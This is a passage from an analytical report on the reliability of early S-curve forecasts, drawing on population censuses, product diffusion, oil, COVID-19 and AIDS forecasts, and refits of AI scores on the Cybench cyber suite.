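The growth rate stays between 3.0% and 3.3% a year in all six fits, while the ceiling ranges from 79 to 431 million. Sandberg and colleagues expect this pattern from early data. It affects the 180 million threshold much more than the 100 million one. Every fit from 1850 on puts the 100 million crossing within 11 years of the actual date, and the 1850 fit does so more than sixty years ahead. The dates for 180 million are spread over 76 years, and the last two fits are further off than the two before them. The 1890 fit came within four years of the actual date, but mostly by luck, because the population reached 180 million through a slump followed by a boom.

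These dates are also very sensitive to small errors in the counts. *U.S. Population Data* lists the 1870 population as 39.8 million, about 3% above the figure that Pearl and colleagues used. With that correction, the ceiling of the 1870 fit rises from 223 to 354 million, and the predicted date for reaching 180 million moves from 1967 to 1939. A 3% error in the 1910 count would have moved the ceiling of the 1920 curve by only about a tenth. Few capability suites are as precise as even the 1870 census. On a suite of 40 tasks, the sampling error at a score of 18% is a third of the score.

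### Other curves through the same data

A good fit is weak evidence for a particular S-curve, because rival curves usually fit too. *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (Winley, 2011) reports that in 1940 the mathematician William Feller took S-shaped data from an experiment, picked several S-shaped functions at random and ranked them by the usual measures of fit, and the logistic came last. Feller concluded that the logistic's agreement with observed growth added nothing significant to whatever plausibility its derivation already gave it. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, had likewise seen no particular reason to expect the Gompertz curve to fit a wider range of data than other S-curves with three constants.

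Pearl and Reed wrote in their 1920 paper that fitting a curve cannot by itself reveal the law behind the growth. They based their law on an argument about unused capacity, but they could not determine from that argument how large the capacity was or whether it would stay the same.

Technology forecasters have many more curves to choose from. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when growth stops speeding up. They chose between models by fit and stability, and tested this method on simulated series whose generating process they knew. The right class was easier to identify than the best model. Sandberg and colleagues quote Meade and Islam's conclusion that a series often contains too little evidence to identify its model, and that measures of fit alone are an inadequate guide.

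Meade and Islam responded by combining the forecasts of several models instead of choosing one, and the combinations tended to outperform the individual models. A forecaster of pass rates could do the same with the logistic and Gompertz curves, which put the 80% crossing 2.1 and 3.2 years away in the earlier example, for an average of about 2.7 years. Averaging reduces the risk from choosing the wrong curve shape, but if both curves assume a ceiling of 100%, it doesn't help when the true ceiling is lower.

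### Market ceilings that follow the sales

The Bass model describes a market of m eventual buyers. Each buys a new product either independently, at a rate p, or by imitation, at a rate q times the share who have already bought it. If N people have bought so far, sales per period are (p + qN/m)(m - N). When p is zero, this is the logistic growth rule, with m as the ceiling and q as the growth rate.

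Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that published estimates of m, the market ceiling, from sales data often lay close to the number of buyers in the last period observed. They also refitted the model to 12 innovations as later observations became available. On average, a 10% increase in the number of buyers went with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated ceiling, a 10% fall in q and a 15% rise in p. If that relationship held while the number of buyers doubled, the estimated ceiling would grow by a little over 40%.

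Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted the Bass model to simulated data from a true Bass process with a fixed market size. The estimates changed by about as much as they had for real markets, so such changes can occur even when the market is not growing and the model is correct. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could underestimate the market by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. The bias depended on the noise, the number of observations and how far the last one was from the true ceiling. The researchers attribute this bias to ill-conditioning, which means the data are not rich enough for the complexity of the model.

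When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to the Bass model to correct its possible faults, its estimates for six innovations changed more with each new observation. Adding a second S-curve for reasoning to a model of AI progress could also make its estimates less stable, unless the model is fitted to much more data.

However, the estimated ceiling does not always rise as data are added. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found opposite patterns of change depending on the skew of the diffusion curve, that is, on whether growth is faster before or after the peak in sales. Pearl and Reed's ceiling fell when three more censuses were added. Van den Bulte and Lilien's simulations are good evidence that early estimates tend to be too low when the model is right, but a forecaster who doubts the shape of the curve cannot correct the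 bias simply by raising the ceiling.

### Oil and solar power

In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. A peak in yearly production is the midpoint of the S-curve for cumulative production, so Hubbert was in effect forecasting two midpoints. US output peaked in 1970, but shale drilling raised it to new records almost half a century later. World output kept rising well after 2000. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later forecasts that the world peak was near, though not all came from fitted S-curves.

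Oil forecasters had long production records and good reason to believe in a ceiling, because the ground contains a finite amount of oil. But the amount that companies can profitably extract depends on prices and technology, and both have changed. Sandberg and colleagues note that Hubbert's bell-shaped curve often matches extraction within a region. World output is the sum of output from regions that companies opened up at different times, so there is less reason to expect it to follow one curve.

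Hubbert's date for the American oil peak is also limited evidence that early fits can estimate ceilings. The midpoint date depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so if cumulative output is growing at 7% a year, doubling the estimate of recoverable oil delays the peak by only ten years. A forecaster can therefore date the midpoint tolerably well with a poor estimate of the ceiling, as long as the growth rate holds. The date for a level near the ceiling would be much less reliable, as it was for the American population.

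Scott Alexander cites official forecasts of solar power as one example of slowdowns predicted too early. The International Energy Agency repeatedly projected that yearly installations would soon level off, but they kept growing. The agency built its projections from scenarios of policy and cost, not by fitting an S-curve to past installations, so its errors support Alexander's claim but are not evidence of how well S-curve fits perform.

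### Market shares and the rules of an experienced forecaster

The best case for early fits comes from technologies that replace older ones. John Fisher and Robert Pry studied substitutions such as detergent for soap and synthetic fibres for natural ones. They assumed that a new product with a few per cent of the market would replace the old one completely, so they set the ceiling at a market share of 100%. With that ceiling, many substitutions stayed close to a straight line on their logit plots, which resemble the fixed-ceiling method for pass rates.

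Fisher and Pry's forecasts relied heavily on the assumption that a new product would completely replace the old one. A product that stalls at 5% of the market never does so, and it is less likely to appear in a collection of successful fits. A third product can also arrive and take customers from both. Early data can give a useful date for the substitution if the assumption holds, but forecasters cannot tell from those data whether it will.

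Modis, who has made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits, is the most experienced defender of the method, but he did not score the forecasts as a group, so the number of fits doesn't show how well they predicted. Despite his enthusiasm for S-curves, he wants a forecaster to identify a well-defined population that can multiply and a limited resource for which its members compete. If there is no such mechanism, he accepts an S-curve only if the data already fit a large section of it, which rules out an early fit based on appearance alone.

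The American population was a poor candidate for an S-curve by this standard. Modis argues that the Soviet Union was a better one, because its mix of cultures changed little and it was isolated from the outside world. The United States took 150 years to take shape and kept receiving people from different cultures. He made this comparison long after Pearl and Reed's curve had failed, but a forecaster in 1920 could have applied the same test.

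Modis also warns that the choice of series can matter as much as the fit. Fitting an S-curve to Microsoft's yearly revenue means assuming that revenue will settle at a permanent level, while fitting one to its cumulative revenue means assuming that yearly revenue will eventually fall to nothing. The two fits give dramatically different forecasts from the same accounts. He also asks forecasters to state a confidence level, because an error of 10% usually refers to 68% confidence, which leaves almost one chance in three of a larger error. Ten years after fitting a curve to AIDS cases in the United States, he found that some of the old figures had been restated by up to 80%.

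He says a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period covered by the data. If competitors launched powerful new products several times in that period, another launch is no reason to reject the forecast. This condition is more useful than Pearl and Reed's exception for cataclysms, because a forecaster can list the relevant events beforehand. The forecaster must still judge which events are of the same kind. A new method for training AI models, for example, might count as another in a long series of improvements or as a kind of event that isn't in the data.

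### What a capability suite has in common with the successes

Knowing the ceiling made the largest difference to how much an early fit could achieve. Fisher and Pry were forecasting market share, which has a ceiling of 100% by definition, while Pearl and Reed and users of the Bass model had to infer the ceiling from the data. A pass rate also has a ceiling of 100% by definition, although its effective ceiling is uncertain. If the forecaster sets the ceiling at 100%, scores cannot rise above it the way the population rose far above Pearl and Reed's ceiling.

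Stable growth conditions mattered even when the ceiling was unknown. Pearl and Reed's forecast stayed accurate while the pattern of growth remained roughly the same. When that pattern changed, the 1940 version failed despite its longer record and better fit. Capability suites do not clearly meet this condition, because developers change their training methods and computing power, and evaluators change the tools and number of attempts they allow. If a suite also mixes easy and hard tasks, the early scores may reflect progress on only one group.

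A change in the growth rate can change the crossing date. In the earlier example, the best score is 15% now and, with steady growth, reaches 80% after 2.1 years. If the growth rate doubles after the first year, the score reaches 80% after 1.5 years. If the rate halves instead, it takes 3.2 years. All three cases have the same ceiling and the same scores before the change.

Data from beyond the midpoint also help, provided that growth continues to follow the same curve. The bias Van den Bulte and Lilien measured shrinks as the observations approach the true ceiling, which is consistent with Debecker and Modis's simulations. If all of a suite's scores are below the midpoint, the forecaster has to rely on the assumed ceiling and on steady growth instead.

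Evaluators can use Yule's test to check the assumption of steady growth. With the ceiling fixed, they check whether the logits of successive scores rise at the same yearly rate, not only whether the latest score is close to the forecast. In 1950 this check would have exposed a problem even though the population forecast was accurate. On a small suite, the test would take longer to detect a change. With 100 tasks, the sampling error in a 5% score equals about four months of growth at 1.5 logits a year, so a single new model will seldom be enough to show that the pace has changed.

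## What early S-curve fits achieved in epidemics

S-curves fitted before an epidemic's peak have often been badly wrong about both the final number of cases and the date when growth would slow. These errors occurred even though epidemiologists understand why cases follow an S-curve much better than market researchers understand why sales do, and health agencies often publish new counts every day.

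### What sets the ceiling of an epidemic

Infected people infect others, so at first new cases grow in proportion to current ones. Growth slows as fewer susceptible people remain. In the simplest model, where nobody recovers and everyone mixes at random, cumulative cases follow the logistic growth rule exactly, with the whole population as the ceiling. The day with the most new cases is the midpoint.

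When people recover and become immune, the ceiling depends on the reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects while everyone is still susceptible. Once a share 1 - 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease, each new case infects fewer than one other person and the outbreak begins to shrink. Sandberg and colleagues offer this share as a rough guide to the ceiling, but people go on catching the disease while the outbreak shrinks. In the standard model, the final share, z, satisfies

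z = 1 - exp(-R0 z).

With R0 at 2.2, an early estimate for COVID-19, the outbreak begins to shrink when 55% of people have caught the disease and ends at 84%. With R0 at 1.5, the figures are 33% and 58%.

Most of the first COVID-19 outbreaks stopped growing because people met fewer others, long before the virus ran out of people to infect. In Wuhan, new infections had almost ceased by mid-March 2020, with confirmed cases in less than 0.5% of the population. The ceiling of a curve fitted to such counts depended on policy and behaviour, and both could change within weeks.

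### Spain before its peak

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether anyone could have dated the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave in advance. Their model divides the population into susceptible, confined, infected, recovered and dead. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they do essential work or break the rules. In slightly simplified notation, while infections are rare the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

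b s - r

where b is the infection rate, r is the rate at which infected people recover or die, and s is the share of people outside confinement. After t days of lockdown,

s = (p + q exp(-(p + q)t)) / (p + q).

This share starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q). If b times that final share is less than r, infections peak and then decline. If it is more than r, infections keep growing exponentially, but at a lower rate, until susceptible people become scarce. Growth slows in both cases, so a visible slowdown doesn't show which will follow. Castro and colleagues point out that logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent growth that slows without stopping, because both always level off.

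They fitted the model to daily counts of active cases, recoveries and deaths from 1 to 29 March 2020, and took the school closures of 11 March as the start of confinement. Their Bayesian method produced many parameter combinations that fit the data, but infections peaked in only 26% of them. The range of forecasts widened rapidly with time, until it ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth.

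The formula shows how curves that nearly match early on can later diverge widely. With Castro and colleagues' median values (b = 0.425, r = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007 a day), infections never peak through confinement alone and eventually double about once a month. If p is lowered to 0.003, so that fewer people leave confinement each day, infections peak 87 days into the lockdown. On 29 March, 18 days into the lockdown, the two curves differ by 6%. The higher curve is 21% above the lower after 30 days, about twice as high after 60 and four times as high after 90.

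Even with error-free data, the forecasts would have been uncertain. Castro and colleagues generated such data from their model, using parameter values under which confinement never brings a peak, and fitted only the growth phase. The resulting forecasts diverged, and 3% of them included a peak. Part of that spread came from the statistical method, which allowed for noise of unknown size even though the data had none. Real counts do contain noise, however, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecasts.

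Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April. Fits to data that included the peak gave narrower forecast ranges, but actual counts diverged from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. Fits to data up to 9 May still gave a range of about three months, centred on the end of October, for when active cases would fall below 1,000.

### American deaths in the spring of 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) published some of the most influential curve fits of the pandemic. According to the Cleveland Fed (2021), the White House used them for one of its key forecasts. IHME fitted an S-curve to each state's cumulative deaths. It mainly used the cumulative normal distribution, in which daily deaths fall as quickly as they rose. Data from Wuhan, the only place in the dataset where a first wave had ended, strongly influenced the long-range estimates.

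The table gives IHME's forecasts of total US deaths by about the start of August. The figures come from Live Science's *Why a highly-cited coronavirus model now projects thousands fewer US deaths*, the World Economic Forum (2020) and IHME.

| Forecast in 2020 | Deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| 9 April | 60,400 | |
| 29 April | 72,400 | 59,300 to 114,200 |
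| 4 May, new model | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |

More than 68,000 Americans had died by 4 May, according to GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection*. This already exceeded the total that IHME had forecast in early April for the whole period to August. By the end of July, about 150,000 had died. IHME's first range was wide enough to include that number, but its 29 April range, based on another month of data, was much narrower and did not include it.

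A symmetrical curve fit the decline in deaths poorly. Quartz quotes Vos, an IHME researcher, warning that the decline might have a longer tail than the curve predicted. A Johns Hopkins review of *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* says the approach had limited ability to capture slow declines or resurgences. In an explanation for the International Institute of Forecasters (2020), the modellers wrote that assuming a particular family of curves made long-term forecasts feasible and stable. The forecasts were stable because of that assumption, but the decline it assumed was too fast.

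Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, tested the same model's next-day forecasts. Between 30 March and 2 April, deaths fell outside the 95% range in 51% to 76% of states, when about 5% would be normal. The errors also changed direction, from deaths below the range in 47% of states on 30 March to deaths above it in 51% a day later. A next-day forecast hardly depends on the ceiling, so the ranges probably allowed too little for noise in daily reports. IHME's April updates had wider ranges, which usually contained the actual count, but their central forecasts were no more accurate. The May model narrowed the ranges again, and on 4 May they contained the actual count in only 23% of states.

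### A rule of one third

In March 2020, two engineers proposed a way to tell when to trust an early fit. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, fitted S-curves to case counts around the world and divided each fitted ceiling by the latest count. They judged a forecast reliable once this ratio fell below 3, which happens when the count passes a third of the fitted ceiling. If the ratio was between 2 and 3, the ceiling was too high by at most a factor of two. If the ratio was much larger, the ceiling was unreliable and probably far too high.

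They derived the rule from Chinese regions where the outbreak had already ended. When they refitted the curve for each day of those outbreaks, the estimated ceiling usually started 10 to 50 times too high and converged on the true value within 10 to 20 days. Their forecasts assumed that testing and social behaviour would stay the same. They gave no forecast for South Korea, where the trend had visibly broken, and warned that second waves like the one starting in Guangdong could happen elsewhere.

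On 27 March the fitted ceiling for the United States was 272,177 cases and the ratio was 2.68, so the forecast passed the test. By 14 May the country had 1,417,774 cases, more than five times the ceiling, according to *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020). Russia's ratio of 30.64 correctly marked its ceiling of 31,744 cases as unreliable. But the rule also suggested that this ceiling was too high, and by 14 May Russia had eight times as many cases. Brazil's ceiling was 5,288 cases and its ratio was only 1.55. Seven weeks later, Lee and colleagues estimated Brazil's final total at 503,271 cases.

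The test relies on the fitted ceiling, which is the number it is supposed to check. The American count in March was 37% of the fitted ceiling but only 7% of the count on 14 May. Early fits also tend to put the ceiling near twice the latest value, so a fit with this bias has a ratio of about 2 and passes. Sandberg and colleagues think such a rule may be trustworthy only when the forecaster knows the ceiling from independent evidence.

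### A symmetrical forecast for AIDS

In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir forecast that AIDS would soon decline in the United States. They used Farr's law, a rule from 1840 that new cases rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical bell curve, so cumulative cases follow an S-curve. *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (The Globe and Mail, 1990) reports that yearly cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. Those six yearly counts closely fitted a bell curve peaking in late 1988.

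Bregman and Langmuir projected 21,978 new cases for 1988, 18,363 for 1990 and 921 for 1995, by which time the total would have reached 200,000. The forecast for 1995 is essentially the 1982 count reflected about the peak. Researchers at the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Cancer Institute criticised the study in two editorials in the same issue of the journal.

Total U.S. AIDS cases passed 200,000 four years earlier than forecast. CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* counts 206,392 cases by the end of 1991, and CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* (1995) counts 501,310 by October 1995. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More Than 500,000 AIDS Cases Reported in U.S* (1995), health departments reported 59,806 cases in the first ten months of 1995, which is 65 times the forecast for the whole year.

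The CDC widened its definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993, which added cases that the original curve did not cover, but this explains only part of the error. Even if we count only people newly diagnosed with one of the opportunistic illnesses that mark AIDS, there were an estimated 56,730 in 1996, according to a report on CancerNetwork. That was the first year such diagnoses did not rise, about eight years after the forecast peak.

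Growth in AIDS cases did slow. Oncology NEWS International's *CDC Reports Most Recent AIDS Figures* (1996) describes 1995 as the fourth year in a row with an increase of less than 5%. Bregman and Langmuir were right that rapid growth would end, but because their curve was symmetrical, they predicted a collapse instead of a long plateau.

### Pooling, mechanisms and shorter forecasts

When one outbreak has too few data, using data from others can help. Lee and colleagues fitted curves to 40 countries together, so that each country's estimates drew on the rest. They used the Richards curve, an S-curve with an extra parameter that lets it match both the logistic and the Gompertz. Pooling gave lower forecast errors than separate fits at every horizon they tested, from 2 to 28 days, and its advantage tended to grow with the horizon. Adding information about each country, such as its population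 density and testing, made little further difference.

This is good evidence that pooling helps over a few weeks, though perhaps less than the average suggests. Lee and colleagues measured squared errors in numbers of cases, so the United States, with over five times as many cases as Russia, probably dominated the result. Even with pooling, their estimate of the American ceiling was too low. Using data up to 14 May, they put it at 1,760,569 cases, and the actual count had passed that by early June. The other countries' data could supply little information about later waves, because most had not yet had one. Forecasters who pool AI benchmarks face the same difficulty if every suite depends on a common trend that then changes.

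A mechanistic model works from how a disease spreads instead of the shape of past counts. For AIDS, researchers estimated how many people had caught HIV and how long the illness took to appear. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* gives the relation as

A(t) = ∫ I(x) H(t - x) dx

where A(t) is the number of new AIDS cases in year t, H(t - x) is the estimated level of infection x years earlier, and I(x) describes how likely the illness is to take x years to appear. The CDC's projections from this method started too high but moved towards the reported numbers as the estimates improved. The method is sensitive to the assumed incubation times. Even so, it uses information that yearly case counts lack, because many of the next few years' patients already have the virus.

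IHME combined its curve with a transmission model in May 2020. In slides for the National Academies (2020), it reported a median error of 13% at six weeks for a later version, the lowest of the six public models it compared. That accuracy is useful, although IHME made the comparison itself. Including a mechanism does not guarantee that a model can date the peak, since Castro and colleagues' model had one and could not. The Cleveland Fed warns that an unrealistic mechanism reduces accuracy, while a realistic one often makes a forecast much harder to estimate.

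Simple curve fits can still help with decisions that need only a rough forecast a few weeks ahead. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* describes short-term hospital planning as a good use for them. IHME first built its model for the University of Washington's hospitals, whose managers used it to prepare extra beds and reassign staff. Once they knew that demand would soon exceed capacity, they could act without knowing the final number of deaths.

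### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can fail because the curve was wrong or because people changed their behaviour. On 30 March, the day after Castro and colleagues' last data point, Spain's government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The researchers think this may have played an important role in ending the growth, so Spain's peak in April does not show that their 26% was too low.

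A forecast can change the course of an epidemic. Sandberg and colleagues note that if a gloomy forecast leads people to avoid infection, it will later look too pessimistic, and they count that as a success. An optimistic forecast could increase infections by encouraging governments to lift restrictions too soon. Comparing the forecast with the final count can't measure this effect, because no one knows what the count would have been if behaviour hadn't changed.

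IHME's forecasts assumed that states would keep their distancing rules. When IHME doubled its estimate in May, *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* attributed the increase to both the new model and greater movement as restrictions eased. But most people who had died by 4 May had caught the virus by about mid-April, before states began to reopen. Dyer, in *Covid-19*, notes that Americans had started moving around more even before the official easing, which may explain some of those deaths. Reopening cannot explain most of the deaths, so the early April forecast failed mainly because its curve fell too quickly.

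Policy contributed more to later errors. Lohr's *Revisiting COVID-19 Model Predictions from April* gives the example of Arizona, where IHME's April forecast was far too optimistic. Lohr argues that the modellers had no reason in mid-April to expect the state to reopen as early as it did. When forecasters state their assumptions about policy, readers can separate errors caused by policy changes from other errors.

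### From epidemics to capability scores

Unlike the size of an epidemic, a pass rate has a maximum that does not depend on how people behave. The one-third rule is less circular for a test suite because a forecaster can measure the score against 100% instead of a fitted ceiling. However, the rule would leave limited time to prepare. At a growth rate of 1.5 a year, a suite now at 15% reaches a third of its ceiling in about eight months. From there, it takes about five and a half months to reach 50% and 17 months to reach 80%. The rule would still depend on the shape of the curve and on how many tasks are solvable.

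Epidemiologists can check their assumptions more directly than AI forecasters can, by surveying people for antibodies, tracing contacts and measuring incubation times before the case curve bends. A logistic curve in pass rates is usually explained by capability growing steadily through tasks of varied difficulty, but a forecaster has to infer both capability and difficulty largely from test results. Castro and colleagues had 29 daily counts of active cases and could not tell whether a peak was coming. At four record-setting models a year, collecting 29 scores would take about seven years, and developers would probably change their training methods several times in that period.

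Forecasts of dangerous capabilities can also change what developers do. Stronger safeguards may reduce harm without making a model less capable, so models can still reach the predicted level on time. If developers instead delay training or withhold models, public scores may stop rising even though the remaining tasks have not become harder. A curve fitted to those scores would then wrongly show them approaching a ceiling.

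Castro and colleagues' distinction between slower growth and an approaching peak matters especially for time horizons, which have no maximum. If horizons that had doubled every four months began to double every eight, a fitted logistic curve would show the start of a plateau, even though horizons would still grow eightfold in two years.

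## How fitted crossing dates moved on cyber suites

Scores on Cybench, a public cyber suite, have already gone through almost the whole S-curve. The best model solved 7.5% of the suite's tasks in February 2024 and 93% in February 2026. Refitting the curve after each new record gives the crossing dates a forecaster could have predicted at the time, which we can compare with the actual date.

### Two years of Cybench scores

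Cybench has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants exploit deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Its main score is the share of tasks a model solves without hints about intermediate steps. In Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), which introduced the suite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5%, GPT-4o 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus 10%. None of the three solved a task that had taken the first successful human team more than 11 minutes. A forecaster could reasonably have suspected that some of the remaining tasks were much harder, which would delay the date when scores cross 80%.

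The table lists the record-setting models, with time in years since the first. The scores up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense*. That page rounds scores to whole percentages, so the table gives them to the nearest 2.5 points, the step size of a 40-task suite. The last two scores come from Anthropic's system cards, or test reports, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic averaged these scores over repeated attempts and left out one task for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6.

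| Model | Release date | Time (years) | Score | Logit, ceiling 100% | Logit, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | 0 | 7.5% | -2.51 | -2.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 Mar 2024 | 0.049 | 10% | -2.20 | -2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 0.241 | 12.5% | -1.95 | -1.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 0.345 | 17.5% | -1.55 | -1.42 |
| o3-mini | 31 Jan 2025 | 0.961 | 22.5% | -1.24 | -1.10 |
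| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 1.265 | 37.5% | -0.51 | -0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1.621 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 1.774 | 82% | 1.52 | 2.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 1.974 | 93% | 2.59 | none |

On these scores, the actual 80% crossing came on 24 November 2025, with the release of Opus 4.5.

### The crossing date after each new record

Each refit is an ordinary straight line through the logits, with every model weighted equally. If z stands for the logit, the growth rate is

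k = Σ(t - mean t)(z - mean z) / Σ(t - mean t)^2

and the line crosses 80% at

t = mean t + (1.386 - mean z) / k

because the logit of 80% is 1.386 when the ceiling is 100%. With a ceiling of 90%, it is 2.079. For the first four models the mean time is 0.159 years, the mean logit is -2.052 and the growth rate is 2.43 a year. The crossing comes 1.57 years after 15 February 2024, in September 2025.

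The refits below are new calculations from the scores above, not forecasts published at the time. The means and growth rates come from the fits with a 100% ceiling.

| Latest model in the fit | Mean time | Mean logit | Growth rate | 80% crossing, ceiling 100% | 80% crossing, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.159 | -2.052 | 2.43 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| o3-mini | 0.319 | -1.889 | 1.20 | March 2027 | July 2027 |
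| Claude Opus 4 | 0.477 | -1.659 | 1.34 | November 2026 | March 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.640 | -1.393 | 1.47 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.782 | -1.030 | 1.82 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.914 | -0.628 | 2.13 | December 2025 | ruled out |

Adding o3-mini moved the fitted crossing date almost 18 months later. The next three models moved it earlier again, but too slowly. With the ceiling at 100%, the fitted date was 15 months too late after o3-mini, nearly 12 months too late after Opus 4, and nine months too late after Sonnet 4.5. By the time of the Sonnet 4.5 fit, the best score was past the midpoint and the real crossing was eight weeks away. Even the fit that includes Opus 4.5's score of 82% puts the crossing four months after that model's release, because the fitted line passes well below that score.

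The first fit was the most accurate of those made before the crossing, with a date about ten weeks early. With the ceiling set at 90%, it was within a week of the true date. This accuracy was luck, because the four models came out within about four months of one another and, if their sampling errors were independent, the growth rate of 2.4 had a standard error of about 1.8. The fit with a 100% ceiling would have put the crossing in January 2026 if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved six tasks instead of seven, and in June 2025 if it had solved eight. The 90% ceiling also turned out to be too low. Opus 4.6 solved every task in Anthropic's subset at least once in 30 attempts, so that subset's effective ceiling was 100%.

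The choice of ceiling affected the crossing date less than the growth rate did. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 90% delayed the crossing by one to five months. Even with the ceiling fixed at its correct value, the fitted dates were off by nine to fifteen months, because the growth rate was not steady. The logit rose by 0.5 a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini, 2.4 a year from o3-mini to Opus 4, 2.0 a year from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, and 8.6 a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Yule's test is designed to detect this kind of change, but on a 40-task suite the first slowdown could have been partly noise.

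Part of the speedup may have been deliberate. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how the company assigned a small research team to improve Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. Its earlier models had picked up cyber skills as a by-product of general training. A forecaster with only the scores could not have anticipated that change.

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that it had expected Cybench to saturate, given the trajectory of scores. A logit line fitted to the first eight records would have given 76% on the day Opus 4.6 was released, 17 points below the actual score.

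### One attempt or ten, 40 tasks or 35

Some of the jumps reflect how evaluators ran the tests. The next table compares the same models' scores under different conditions. The 35-task scores come from *Cybench*, a web summary of Anthropic's later results.

| Model | Public list | Anthropic, 39 tasks | Anthropic, 37 tasks | Anthropic, 35 tasks | Anthropic, 37 tasks, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
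| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | | | | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% | | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 82% | 79% | 89% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 93% | 100% | |

Whether Opus 4.5 crossed 80% depends on which of its three scores one uses. If the right score is 79%, the crossing came with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That later date reduces the error of the three refits from o3-mini to Sonnet 4.5 by ten weeks and increases the error of the first refit by ten weeks. The choice of tasks can hardly be the only difference between the scores, because 89% on 35 tasks means about 31 solved, while 79% on 37 tasks means only 29. Anthropic probably also changed how it ran the model.

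Mixing sources also exaggerates the last jump. Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% on the public list and 60% in Anthropic's own tests. Using the higher score in the fit moves the predicted crossing from August to July 2026 and lowers the growth rate between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 from 8.6 to 7.2 a year, which is still far above any earlier rate in the series.

Allowing ten attempts per task makes a much larger difference. With ten attempts, the score rose from 35.9% in February 2025 to 76.5% seven months later. A line through the two logits has a growth rate of 3.0 a year and crosses 80% in late October 2025, whereas the single-attempt refit with the same latest model gave August 2026. An attacker can usually try more than once, so a threshold should include an attempt limit before anyone estimates a date for it.

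A starting score from a different test set-up can have the same effect. For a survey described below, Epoch AI gave the best Cybench score in late 2024 as 35%, twice the record in the public series at the time. Adding that score, dated to early December 2024, to those of the first four models gives a crossing in October 2025. Adding o3-mini's 22.5% instead gives March 2027. Two careful forecasters using the same kind of curve could therefore have given dates more than a year apart.

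### Anchoring the curve to the latest record

TakeOverBench fits its logistic curves to the record scores and then anchors each projection so that it starts at the most recent record. A simple way to do this is to keep the fitted growth rate and shift the curve until it passes through the latest score. The crossing is then

t = t_last + (1.386 - z_last) / k

where t_last and z_last are the time and logit of that score. When the latest score lies above the fitted line, anchoring brings the crossing forward; when it lies below, anchoring delays it.

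On the Cybench series, anchoring would have moved the crossing date projected after o3-mini from March to April 2027, the one after Opus 4 from November to October 2026, and the one after Sonnet 4.5 from August to July 2026. These shifts are small because anchoring does not change the growth rate, which was the main source of error. Anchoring does remove the absurd result after Opus 4.5, when the ordinary line put the crossing in the future although the score was already above 80%. However, it also lets a single noisy or unusually strong score move the whole projection.

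Missing scores were a bigger problem than the fitting method. TakeOverBench still listed Sonnet 4.5's 55% as the record when that score was six months old, although Anthropic had since reported 82% and 93%. An anchored projection from the listed scores would have put the crossing in July 2026, several months after it had happened. The project's data collector said in a discussion of the launch that the scores came from public leaderboards and system cards, and that Anthropic publishes more of them than some other developers.

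In the same discussion, a reader of the announcement by PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory noted that the chart projected some suites to reach 100% within a year, and asked whether this meant a takeover by then. The organisers said it did not. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% also never reaches that ceiling, so a date for "100%" depends mostly on where the chart rounds up. At a growth rate of 1.47 a year, for example, going from 99% to 99.9% takes 19 months.

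### What forecasters expected

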